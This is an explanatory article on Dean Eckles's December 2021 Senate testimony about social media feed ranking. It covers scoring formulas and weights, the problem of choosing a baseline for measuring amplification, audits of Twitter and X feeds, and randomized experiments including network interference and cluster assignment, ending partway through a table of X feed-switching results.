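# Dean Eckles on algorithmic transparency and the effects of feed ranking

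## Eckles, the 2021 Senate hearing and how a feed is ranked

Dean Eckles is a social scientist and statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how people influence one another through communication technologies. In December 2021 he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate about feed ranking, in which a social media service scores the available posts to choose which ones a user sees and in what order. The senators wanted to know whether ranking algorithms harm users. Eckles told them that even the companies, with all their data, often struggle to measure what their algorithms do, and he described the kinds of evidence that could help.

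MIT's Sloan School of Management lists Eckles as William F. Pounds Professor of Management, Professor of Marketing and associate director of the Institute for Data, Systems and Society. He was an associate professor at the time of the hearing. According to MIT News' *Advancing social studies at MIT Sloan*, he joined Facebook as an intern around 2010, while he was a doctoral student, and in effect became the main data scientist for the manager in charge of the news feed. He finished his PhD in communication at Stanford in 2012, with a dissertation on peer influence in networks. He then returned to Facebook as a full-time researcher for three years before joining MIT in 2015.

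His methodological specialty is causal inference, the statistical techniques for working out what causes what. This is unusually hard in social networks. In an example he gave MIT News, if Facebook shows people more photos, they post more photos themselves, which changes what all their friends see. If the company showed extra photos to a randomly chosen half of its users, many people in the comparison group would have friends in that half. They would see more photos too, so the measured difference between the groups could be too small. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on which version of the service other people got. Eckles has written several papers on it, including a 2017 article with Karrer and Ugander on designing and analyzing network experiments to reduce the resulting bias.

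### The hearing of 9 December 2021

The Subcommittee on Communications, Media, and Broadband titled its hearing "Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms: Addressing the Harms of Persuasive Technology". The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023), contains the testimony, the exchanges with senators and the witnesses' later written answers. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had recently released internal company documents and testified to Congress about them, and her account shaped the session. The chairman, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, opened by describing algorithms that predict which content will provoke a response and then amplify that content to maximize growth and revenue. The senior Republican, John Thune of South Dakota, was promoting a bill to let users switch to a version of a service without what he called secret algorithms.

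Three other witnesses testified, all mainly on subjects other than measurement. Rose Jackson of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, attributed online harms to a business model of collecting data and targeting advertisements. Jessica González of the advocacy group Free Press Action spoke about privacy and discrimination. James Poulos of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, wanted Congress to protect Americans' right to own powerful computer chips and Bitcoin. Luján had introduced Eckles as the witness who would explain how the algorithms work. Eckles told the senators that he did not typically work directly on public policy.

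His written statement made four main points. First, he contradicted Luján's opening account, saying that ranking at established platforms draws on many signals and is "typically not aimed at simply maximizing short-run engagement", such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. Second, he said the effects of ranking are hard to quantify even with a company's private data, partly because the systems are complicated and partly because people change their behavior, often strategically, when the ranking changes. Third, he said that clear evidence about the broader benefits or harms of algorithmic ranking was lacking, and that simple rankings can make some kinds of manipulation easier. Fourth, he suggested that lawmakers could protect outside researchers who probe these systems and give platforms a clear legal path to share data without exposing people's private information.

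Several terms from the statement recur throughout the debate. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually only from accounts the user follows. It is the alternative that critics of ranking most often propose, though Eckles pointed out that sorting by time is an algorithm too. A baseline is the alternative, such as a chronological feed, with which a ranking algorithm is compared. Algorithmic amplification is the extra reach content gets under the algorithm compared with the baseline. The amount of amplification therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and Eckles doubted that every platform has an obvious one.

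He also disclosed his interests. He was a consultant to Twitter. Facebook, Amazon, IBM, Boston Globe Media, the World Bank and the US Air Force had funded his research, and Amazon, Facebook and Netflix had sponsored a conference he helped to organize. He held significant financial interests in Amazon, Google, Salesforce and GoFundMe, and some of his research relied on data agreements with companies he did not name. The ties to Facebook and Twitter matter most because his statement relies on experiments those companies ran. Both companies would also have welcomed his first key point, which is a reason to check it against other evidence. His description of ranking makes some checking possible.

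### From inventory to score

Eckles's main example was a feed like Instagram's or Snapchat's, which shows photos and videos from accounts the user follows. Ranking starts from the inventory, all the posts the service could show the user at a given moment. Most people do not spend enough time on these services to see even half of what the accounts they follow have shared, so the ranking determines which posts they miss. The inventory may also include less obvious items, such as a friend's comment on another friend's photo or a public photo in which someone has tagged a friend.

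The company turns its goals for the feed into metrics, usually measured for each user, such as the share of days on which the person logs in, the time they spend, the number of photos they post, the revenue from the ads they see, and their answers to a survey about the service. Ideally the company would choose the ordering of posts that most improves these metrics, but it cannot do so directly, because a hundred posts allow more than 10^156 orderings and a metric such as days logged in doesn't show which post should have been ranked first on a given day.

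So platforms break the problem into smaller pieces. For every post in the inventory, statistical models predict how likely the viewer is to like it, comment on it, watch it for some number of seconds, hide it, or unfollow the person who posted it. Platforms train the models on records of what people saw and what they then did. If someone often comments on a certain friend's photos, the models will predict that a comment on the next one is likely. Companies sometimes add a little random noise to the scores so that they can also record how people react to posts in unusual positions. Some models predict opinions instead of actions. Facebook paid a panel of users to rate the posts in their feeds in detail, and a model trained on such ratings can estimate whether a viewer would call a post important or informative if asked.

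The platform then combines the predictions into one number. In Eckles's notation, slightly simplified, where P stands for a predicted probability and w for a weight, the formula is:

score = w_like × P(like) + w_comment × P(comment) + … + w_hide × P(hide)

The weights determine how much each predicted action counts in a post's score. Actions that suggest the viewer is unhappy with a post, such as hiding it, get negative weights. The platform sorts the posts by score and usually applies further rules, for example to stop one person's posts from filling the screen.

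This invented example shows what a negative weight can do. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a hide −50, and the models have made predictions for two posts.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
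| Hide | −50 | 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.001 | −0.05 |
| **Score** | | | **−0.10** | | **0.15** |

The viewer is twice as likely to like Post A as Post B, and twice as likely to comment on it. Counting only likes and comments, A would score 0.40 and B 0.20. But the viewer is also ten times as likely to hide A, and that one-in-a-hundred chance puts A's score below B's, so the less engaging post ranks first. This order depends on the size of the penalty. With a hide weight of −20 instead of −50, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.18, so A ranks first.

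Someone therefore has to choose the weights. Managers sometimes set them by judgment, but Eckles wrote that companies often use A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a service. One group might get a feed with a heavier penalty for hides while another keeps the current feed, and after some weeks analysts compare the groups on the metrics the company cares about. A company might look for the weights that most increase "meaningful social interaction", Facebook's term for exchanges between people that it considers worthwhile, without reducing revenue too much. The formula scores individual posts, but the tests measure how the weights affect users over time, so the company can choose weights that serve its goals.

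The prediction models may contain billions of numbers, too many for anyone to read, but the weights form a short list. Eckles told Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that the weights give a good picture of what a platform values. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, citing Haugen's documents, complained that Facebook had given an angry emoji five times the weight of a like.

### Do platforms just maximize engagement?

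Eckles's claim about short-run engagement rests mainly on ranking features such as hide penalties and survey predictions, which would be of no use to a company that wanted only immediate clicks and comments. He also pointed to a leaked Facebook test in which users with a chronological feed spent more time on the service, which suggests that the company was giving up some viewing time with its usual ranking.

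The claim is limited, because one of the metrics he listed, the share of days on which people log in, also measures engagement, just over a longer period. A company may rank irritating posts lower only because irritated people leave. His description is also consistent with a feed ranked mostly for engagement, with small corrections. And the claim covers only "established" companies. When Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska asked whether designers consider the ethics of their work, Eckles answered that firms with some breathing room and a large technical staff do. He added that this often happens only after an engineer has built something quickly, it has grown big, and data scientists have to clean up the mess.

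He named one large exception, TikTok. Four days before the hearing, *The New York Times* had published Ben Smith's article "How TikTok Reads Your Mind", which included what was said to be TikTok's scoring equation. Eckles told Thune that it matched the formula in his own statement, except that it appeared to lack negative signals and survey data. He had written the statement without knowledge of TikTok's system, and he said he was relying on press reporting. If the reporting was right, one of the most popular feeds in the world ranked videos by predicted engagement alone, and he suggested that policymakers push such platforms towards more sophisticated algorithms.

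Since then, one platform has published enough for outsiders to compare its formula with his. Twitter released much of its ranking code in 2023, shortly before it became X. The formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The current system keeps the same design with newer models. X explained in May 2026 that its "For You" feed gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the service. A version of Grok, the company's AI model, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen predicted actions. Most are positive, such as replying, reposting or sharing, but four are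 negative: marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author, and reporting the post.

In August 2026 X also published the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today, summarizing a Business Insider analysis, put a share by copied link at about 20 points, or forty times a like, and a reply at about 5. The penalties are larger. By early December a predicted "not interested" counted for −55.72 points and a like for 0.708, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the published code. One "not interested" therefore cancels almost 79 likes. On these figures, a chance of about 0.13 percent that a viewer will click "not interested" is enough to cancel the contribution of a 10 percent chance of a like.

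This fits Eckles's account of how ranking works, which he gave well before any of the code was public. It gives less support to the reassuring reading of his first point. The fifteen actions are all things a user does on X, and they do not include a prediction of what the user would say about a post if asked, which was the other half of his case that platforms consider more than engagement. An August 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that the "For You" feed put engagement above everything else and served more ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger, to people who identified as Democrats, according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026). That finding is compatible with large penalties, because a post that makes someone furious may well draw a reply instead of a click on "not interested", and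 a formula that only counts replies gives a furious one the same points as a friendly one. X has since built labels that remove the reply points from posts that seem intended to attract replies, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that the company had switched this on.

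## Comparing rankings and citing cases: what counts as amplification

X's published weights show which reactions the company rewards, but not which posts reach more people as a result, which was the senators' worry. Eckles considered randomized trials the best way to find out, but outsiders can rarely run one on a platform. Instead they feed an algorithm different inputs, compare two rankings of the same inventory, or point to cases in which a recommendation came before some harm. Eckles discussed all of these methods in his written statement and thought people could easily read too much into the results.

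Varying the inputs means giving an algorithm items that differ in one respect and seeing how it treats them. Marketers do this informally when they post many versions of a message to learn which gets the most reach. Eckles cited a more careful example in the hearing record published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) found that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs made more errors for some groups than for others. He also cited researchers who placed advertisements on Facebook and found that changing only the picture altered the mix of men and women who saw them.

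The method is harder to use on a feed. Anyone can give a photograph to a face classifier, but a feed's scores also depend on each viewer's history and other signals, many of which exist only in the company's own formats. Outsiders also lack a realistic sample of posts to test. Even a clean result would show only that the algorithm responds to some feature of a post, not how often people see such posts.

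### Eckles's argument about baselines

Comparing two rankings seems to get closer to what people actually see. Eckles's case against relying on such comparisons has four premises:

1. An algorithm amplifies a post only relative to some baseline.
2. Some platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, have no obvious baseline.
3. A comparison of two rankings for one user at one moment holds everyone's behavior fixed.
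4. If a platform really changed its ranking, behavior would not stay fixed. Users would unfollow accounts or spend more or less time on the service, and politicians and publishers would post differently.

He concluded that these comparisons can mislead people about what an algorithm amplifies and so are a poor basis for assigning moral or legal responsibility.

Whether a TikTok video counts as amplified depends on the baseline feed it is compared with. Suppose a video gets a million views, mostly from people who don't follow its creator. Compared with a feed of followed accounts only, most of those views count as amplification. Compared with a feed that shows everyone the most popular videos, the same video might have lost reach. Compared with a chronological feed of every new upload, almost anything people enjoy watching counts as amplified, whether it is a cooking lesson or a conspiracy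 theory. Eckles warned that writing one baseline into policy could lead to "absurd conclusions" for many platforms.

Twitter was an easier case because it offered users both an algorithmic feed and a roughly chronological one. The main difficulty there is that users change their behavior in response to what a feed shows them. Eckles asked the senators to imagine a relative who posts about fishing but also posts a lot about politics you disagree with. The algorithm predicts that you will ignore the political posts, so it shows you the fishing posts and only a few of the political ones. This looks like a filter bubble, a feed that shields people from opposing views, but a chronological feed might show you so many of the political posts that you unfollow the relative and then see none of them.

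In a hypothetical example, the relative makes 10 political posts a week. The algorithmic feed shows you 2 of them every week for a year. The chronological feed shows you all 10 until you unfollow the relative after four weeks.

| Period | Political posts you see: algorithmic feed | Political posts you see: chronological feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| First 20 weeks | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
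| Full year | 104 | 40 | 2.6 |

In the first week the algorithm cuts your exposure to the relative's politics by 80 percent, but over the year it more than doubles your exposure. Researchers would therefore find opposite effects in a month-long study and a year-long study, even if they counted correctly in both.

For the example to hold on average, though, most users would have to unfollow the relative. Suppose some users unfollow after four weeks and the rest put up with the posts all year. The chronological feed still shows more of the relative's politics on average unless about 87 percent unfollow. If the algorithm had shown 8 of the 10 posts each week instead of 2, about 22 percent would be enough. So people's reactions can reverse a small difference between two rankings much more easily than a large one. Eckles showed that a reversal is possible, but he didn't estimate how often it happens.

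Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic faced the same problem in 2015. They reported that the company's feed contained less politically opposing content than people's friends had shared. As Eckles noted, they cautioned that this did not directly show what would happen with a chronological feed.

### What audits of Twitter and X found

An audit is a study that probes a ranking system from the outside. Eckles gave a small one as an example. In *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) set up eight automated Twitter accounts, each following the same accounts as a real user from a different Twitter community. They collected each account's algorithmic and chronological feeds twice a day for a month in early 2020. The algorithmic feed featured more than twice as many different accounts as the chronological one. Tweets with links to other websites made up 51 percent of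 the chronological feed but less than 20 percent of the algorithmic feed.

Eckles cited the companion paper, *Curating Quality?* (2021), the same researchers' study of news. The mix of sources stayed fairly stable, but "junk news" sites made up a slightly larger share of the links in the algorithmic feed. Whether that counts as amplifying junk news depends on the measure. If a chronological feed shows 100 links, 5 of them to junk sites, and an algorithmic feed shows 50 links, 3 of them to junk sites, the share of junk rises from 5 to 6 percent, but the user sees fewer junk links. Bandy and Diakopoulos concluded that the algorithm played a fairly minor role compared with human behavior, platform incentives and content moderation.

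*How we Audited Twitter's Timeline Curation Algorithm*, published in Towards Data Science, acknowledges that its eight accounts cannot represent Twitter but notes that the main effects appeared in all eight. Test accounts also can't show how users react to a feed, for example by unfollowing a relative who annoys them, and this weakness matters for Eckles's argument.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their algorithmic feed. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, including what emotions the author expressed, whether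 a political tweet attacked the other side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives the main differences between the feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. By the usual convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
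| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than the newest tweets from accounts they followed, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones. This counts against a generous reading of Eckles's claim that established platforms look beyond short-run engagement. Twitter may have taken users' opinions into account to some extent, but it did not give them the political tweets they said they wanted.

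Milli and colleagues also tried a second baseline, in which they re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted to see and kept the top ten. Twitter's feed was angrier and more hostile than this one too, so the finding does not depend only on using a chronological baseline. A drawback of the re-ranked feed is that it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, while attacks on those opponents stayed about as common.

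The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. But *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also used a browser extension and found that the algorithm favored emotional and toxic tweets, compared with what users had subscribed to. Since separate groups of real users produced similar results, the finding is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

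The follow list may matter more than the ranking for the political slant of a feed. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, analyzed 18 automated accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections. Each first followed one Senate candidate, then gradually added others. The politics of the accounts they followed best predicted the slant of what they saw, and the algorithm added a small shift to the right for every group. It also showed right-leaning and neutral accounts more tweets related to false or misleading election stories. The automated accounts never liked or shared anything, so the results apply only to what the algorithm does with a follow list alone.

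The most recent audit, which 404 Media reported as evidence about ragebait, is *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024, before X's recent changes. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with users' own values was 0.30 for the posts available from followed accounts and −0.15 for the values the algorithm favored when choosing among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

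Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats in particular often replied to posts that did not, and the company's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, and the study had 961 labeled engagements from 149 people, which suggests about 65 replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

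None of these audits changed what people saw over a longer period, so Eckles's objection about behavior applies to all of them. Earlier rankings and suggestions also affect the chronological feeds used for comparison, because they helped to shape whom each user follows. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, who took their definition of amplification from Eckles's testimony, simulated this problem in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their simulation had 100 accounts, an algorithm that gave some of them an undeserved boost, and users who followed some of the accounts they saw. After 50 rounds, the boosted accounts had the same reach under the algorithm as under a chronological feed, however large the boost, because the follow lists already reflected the favoritism. When the simulation began with an unbiased past, accounts with a large boost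 had about four times the reach under the algorithm as under a chronological feed.

The simulated users, unlike real people, followed accounts at random, so the size of the effect means little. But the simulation shows that an audit can find no amplification even on a platform that has favored certain accounts for years. Such a result could be too reassuring, whereas the result in Eckles's example of the relative might be too alarming.

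### Killings without a ranked feed

Critics of ranking often cite cases instead of comparisons, such as someone who joins a group that an algorithm recommended and later takes part in violence. Eckles found it "quite plausible" that ranking had directly caused particular harms, and also that it had caused particular benefits and prevented other harms. He questioned how much of an outcome to blame on ranking when social media has so many other features.

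He used WhatsApp as a comparison. It has no ranking algorithm that decides which group messages people see, yet false rumors spread through it led to lynchings and other violence in India. In his research with Garimella on politics-related WhatsApp groups there, images that journalists had identified as misinformation made up about 13 percent of all images shared.

This weakens arguments from cases because it shows that such harm can happen without ranking. If a rumor spreads through a ranked feed and someone dies, the rumor might have spread anyway. But this doesn't show that ranking is harmless, any more than lung cancer in people who never smoked shows that cigarettes are. Suppose rumors would lead to 10 attacks a year without ranking and 25 with it. Ranking would then be responsible for 15 attacks, but an investigator looking at the 25 one by one might be unable to tell which. WhatsApp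 is also a very different service, on which messages arrive from contacts and groups, so we can't use its record to estimate what Facebook would be like without ranking. Eckles acknowledged that the example "hardly proves that algorithmic ranking does not matter".

### Can anyone measure amplification?

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue in *Making Amplification Measurable* that researchers can measure amplification if they define the content in question, name the baseline, count how many times people saw the content, separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' behavior, and state the period to which the result applies. Stray and his colleagues accept that no baseline is neutral and recommend comparing several. They call the resulting quantity relative algorithmic amplification, which is the change in what people see when one algorithm replaces another and user behavior stays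 constant.

This solves much of the baseline problem, because a claim such as "compared with a chronological feed, this algorithm showed people more angry tweets in February 2023" is clear and others can check it. It handles behavior less well. Stray and colleagues want researchers to state a period because people adapt, which took three to six months in some experiments, but their definition holds behavior constant. In the example of the relative, that means you never unfollow. The chronological feed then shows you 520 political posts in a year and the algorithm shows you 104, so the ratio stays at 0.2 however long the study lasts. The ratio of 2.6 appears only if you can respond to what you see by unfollowing.

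Both numbers are useful. The 0.2 describes what the algorithm does with the posts available to it, which matters for judging the company's choices. The 2.6 describes what would change if the company switched to a chronological feed, which a lawmaker would need to know before requiring one. Eckles's argument holds as a warning against using an audit to predict the effects of such a switch. Stray and colleagues largely concede this, since they suspect that researchers may only ever be able to estimate short-run effects.

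Short-run exposure can matter in itself, however. Lum and Lazovich suggest that for plainly harmful material, such as terrorist recruitment, platforms should drop the baseline and count how many people see it. If a thousand people watch a recruitment video, the harm is the same even if a chronological feed would have shown it to them too. Similarly, the readers who felt worse about their political opponents after seeing the posts Twitter chose did so regardless of how they might later have changed whom they followed, though Milli and colleagues could not say whether the feeling lasted. But a simple count does not show how much of the exposure the ranking caused.

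In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Laufer and Nissenbaum quote Eckles's warning about simple comparisons but object to defining amplification as a departure from a baseline feed, because this can excuse whatever the baseline does as neutral. They prefer to ask whether a ranking system suits its purpose, such as helping people find trustworthy information. Eckles had not called chronological feeds neutral, and he had warned that simple rankings are easy to manipulate, so the objection applies less to him than to people who treat the baseline as a standard of fairness.

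Eckles's argument therefore applies most strongly to broad claims about what a platform would be like without its algorithm, and much less strongly to a finding that states its baseline and period, such as the one about angry political tweets. The size of the error in the broad claims depends on how much people change their behavior when their feeds change, and measuring that requires changing some people's feeds.

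## Randomized experiments on users' feeds

Eckles told the senators that people regard randomized trials as a "gold standard" for learning about cause and effect, in social media as in medicine. When users choose their own feeds, those who choose different feeds may also differ in other ways. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users of X, 24 percent of whom had chosen the chronological feed. Those users were older on average than the others, more of them had a college education (63 percent against 56 percent), and more of them used X for hard news. Comparing the two groups' politics would mix the effect of the feed with the effects of age, education and other traits. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody has measured, so a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from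 the feed.

Eckles cited a trial in which Facebook ranked "hard news" from established outlets higher than usual in the feeds of more than a million Americans before the 2012 presidential election. According to a preliminary analysis, this increased their political knowledge, changed their policy preferences and raised turnout. Eckles took the result as evidence that ranking matters, but the comparison group also had an algorithmic feed, so the trial provides little evidence about chronological feeds. The new ranking also changed only a small fraction of the posts people saw. He considered that partly an advantage, because a small change gives users and publishers less reason to behave differently.

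### Two chronological tests on Facebook

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off feed ranking for 0.05 percent of users. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2021) first reported the experiment in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, using leaked documents, and he let Eckles read the internal report. Excerpts in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) give the main results. People spent more time scrolling, apparently looking for something interesting, and saw more advertisements, so revenue rose. They also hid 50 percent more posts and saw twice as many from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. Eckles added that exposure to probable "bad" content, such as spam and posts that people shared and then deleted, increased dramatically.

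He was somewhat cautious about the test because important details were missing. The internal report's author had also warned that some effects might reverse as people removed friends, left groups, or came to expect less of Facebook and visited less often.

In a later, longer test during the 2020 election, academics working with Meta moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. The chronological group spent substantially less time on both platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on each. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But their political knowledge and polarization, including their feelings about the other party, did not detectably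 change. In a related experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and according to Fortune (2023) those users saw less political news and much less news from untrustworthy sources.

Time on Facebook rose in the first test and fell in the second. The simplest explanation is the 2018 author's, that people search harder at first and then lose patience. But in an internal document published by Gizmodo, an employee remarked that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever Facebook disables ranking, which doesn't fit a slow loss of patience. The two chronological feeds may also have differed. The 2018 version let in many posts from unfamiliar pages, and scrolling past them makes it take longer to find friends' posts. Differences between the samples could matter too, since everyone in the 2020 study had agreed to take part.

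The disagreement makes the leaked test weaker evidence for Eckles's claim that Facebook was not simply maximizing short-run engagement. He may still be right, but a company interested only in engagement would have good reason to use ranking if it keeps people on the service longer over three months.

### Political reach on Twitter

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of accounts on the old chronological one. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily users, with a random 4 percent of accounts with the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw tweets by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In their measure, amplification of 100 percent means a person with the ranked feed was twice as likely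 to see at least one of the tweets.

All the major parties gained reach from the algorithm. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party on the right gained more than the largest on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167 percent and the Liberals 43 percent. In Britain, the Conservatives gained 176 percent and Labour 112 percent. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that algorithms favor extremes.

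When the researchers measured each politician separately, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. This can happen because a party's reach counts each viewer once, however many of its politicians the viewer sees. Suppose the chronological and ranked groups are the same size, and two politicians from one party each reach 100 people in the first and 200 in the second. Each politician's amplification is 100 percent. If the two share all their viewers in each group, the party's amplification is also 100 percent. But if they share all their viewers in the chronological group and none in the ranked group, the party's reach goes from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300 percent. The right's advantage is therefore a finding about parties' combined audiences, and it doesn't mean that a typical right-wing politician got a bigger boost.

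Eckles considered the length of this experiment a strength. By 2020 users had had years to adjust whom they followed, so the results already reflected changes such as unfollowing an annoying relative. The comparison was still imperfect, because the chronological group continued to get algorithmic suggestions of accounts to follow, and Twitter had used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed kept changing. His main objection was that the experiment did not show what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed.

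### When friends have different feeds

One reason is interference, the problem in his example of friends and photos. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, later published as their 2017 article, define the effect a company would want to know. Slightly simplified, it is:

effect = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(everyone gets the new feed) − Yᵢ(nobody gets it)]

Here N is the number of users, Yᵢ is the outcome for user i (such as photos posted per week), and Σ means adding up over all users. Researchers can't observe both situations at once, and in an ordinary trial they observe neither.

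Suppose, as an invented example, that people with the old feed post 10 photos a week. The new feed adds 2 directly and up to 4 more through friends, in proportion to the share of a person's friends who have it.

| Who gets the new feed | Photos per week: new feed | Photos per week: old feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, compared with nobody | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| A random half of individuals | 14 | 12 | 2 |
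| A random half of clusters | 15.6 | 10.4 | 5.2 |

If the company tosses a coin to choose each person's feed, about half of everyone's friends get the new feed, whichever feed the person has. The influence of friends adds 2 photos to both groups, so it cancels out, and the measured effect is only a third of the true size.

The third row shows the remedy that Eckles and his colleagues studied, tossing a coin for each cluster of connected users. In one version, the researcher picks a user, sets aside everyone within a chosen number of friendship links, picks another user from those left, and continues until nobody remains. Each person then joins the cluster of the nearest picked user, and everyone in a cluster gets the same feed. If 80 percent of each person's friends are in that person's cluster, as assumed in the table, then on average 90 percent of the friends of someone with the new feed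 also have it, compared with 10 percent of the friends of someone with the old feed. This is much closer to comparing everyone having the new feed with nobody having it.

Assignment by cluster makes the estimate less precise because there are fewer clusters than people. In simulations, Eckles and colleagues found that the reduction in bias often outweighed this loss of precision, especially in networks with tight groups and strong influence between friends. Restricting the analysis to people whose friends mostly had the same feed reduced the bias further, but often lost so much precision that the comparison without this restriction was better overall. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes assignment by cluster as an established method, which Meta has used with communities it detected in its social network. The method depends on having many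 links within clusters and few between them.

Twitter's experiment did not use clusters. Huszár and colleagues cited Eckles, Karrer and Ugander and acknowledged that interference biased their results, but they chose a simple comparison because more elaborate methods would not guarantee an unbiased answer either. They expected interference to make the two groups more alike, so they thought the true effects of ranking were probably larger than those they reported. Eckles wrote that he "would not be surprised" if key results disappeared or even reversed.

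### A politician who posts more

The two views differ because they concern different reactions. In the photo example, friends pass on the feed's effect, so a mixed network hides part of it. Eckles was thinking about strategic response, in which politicians and their staff change what, when or how often they post to gain reach under a particular ranking. These changes can work against the feed's effect.

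A hypothetical politician posts twice a day. In a trial with two equally large groups, each post reaches 100 people in the algorithmic group and 50 in the chronological group, so the algorithm seems to double the politician's daily views from 100 to 200. The platform then gives everyone a chronological feed. The politician's staff notice that newer posts appear first, so they start posting six times a day. If each post still reaches 50 people in a group of the same size, the six posts bring 300 views, compared with 200 under the algorithm. The trial accurately measured the reach of the two posts, but switching everyone to the chronological feed raises the politician's reach by half instead of halving it, because the staff post more often.

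The trial could not have revealed this, because the politician had no reason to post six times during it. On Twitter, staff who adapted their posts to the chronological group would have been writing for about 1% of accounts. Assigning users by cluster would help little, since a national politician has followers in nearly every cluster and usually posts the same things to all of them.

The reversal happens only if the politician posts more than everybody else. Four posts instead of six would only bring reach back to 200. If every account tripled its output while people read no more than before, each post would reach about 17 people. Six posts would then bring the politician 100 views again, and the apparent doubling would be correct.

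A similar calculation applies to the gap between parties. The algorithm multiplied the reach of Canada's Conservatives by 2.67 and that of the Liberals by 1.43, a ratio of almost 1.9. To cancel this difference on an entirely chronological Twitter, the Conservatives' new tactics would have to multiply their reach by about 1.9 times the Liberals' factor. This could happen if the Conservatives had tuned their posts to the algorithm much more skillfully than the Liberals had, but it would not be enough for all parties to post more often.

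Eckles had evidence that political groups respond to simple rankings. During the 2019 Indian election, he and his colleagues used phones to join public political groups on WhatsApp. They watched members coordinate their tweets and push dozens of hashtags onto Twitter's list of trending topics, which he described to the Senate Commerce Committee as "pretty much just a popularity ranking". Members could check the list to see whether their efforts were working. This shows that organized campaigns will exploit a transparent ranking when they can, but it doesn't show how much they would gain from a chronological feed.

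### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran the later experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Because the researchers knew which feed each person had used before, they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, compared with people who kept their old feed.

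| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
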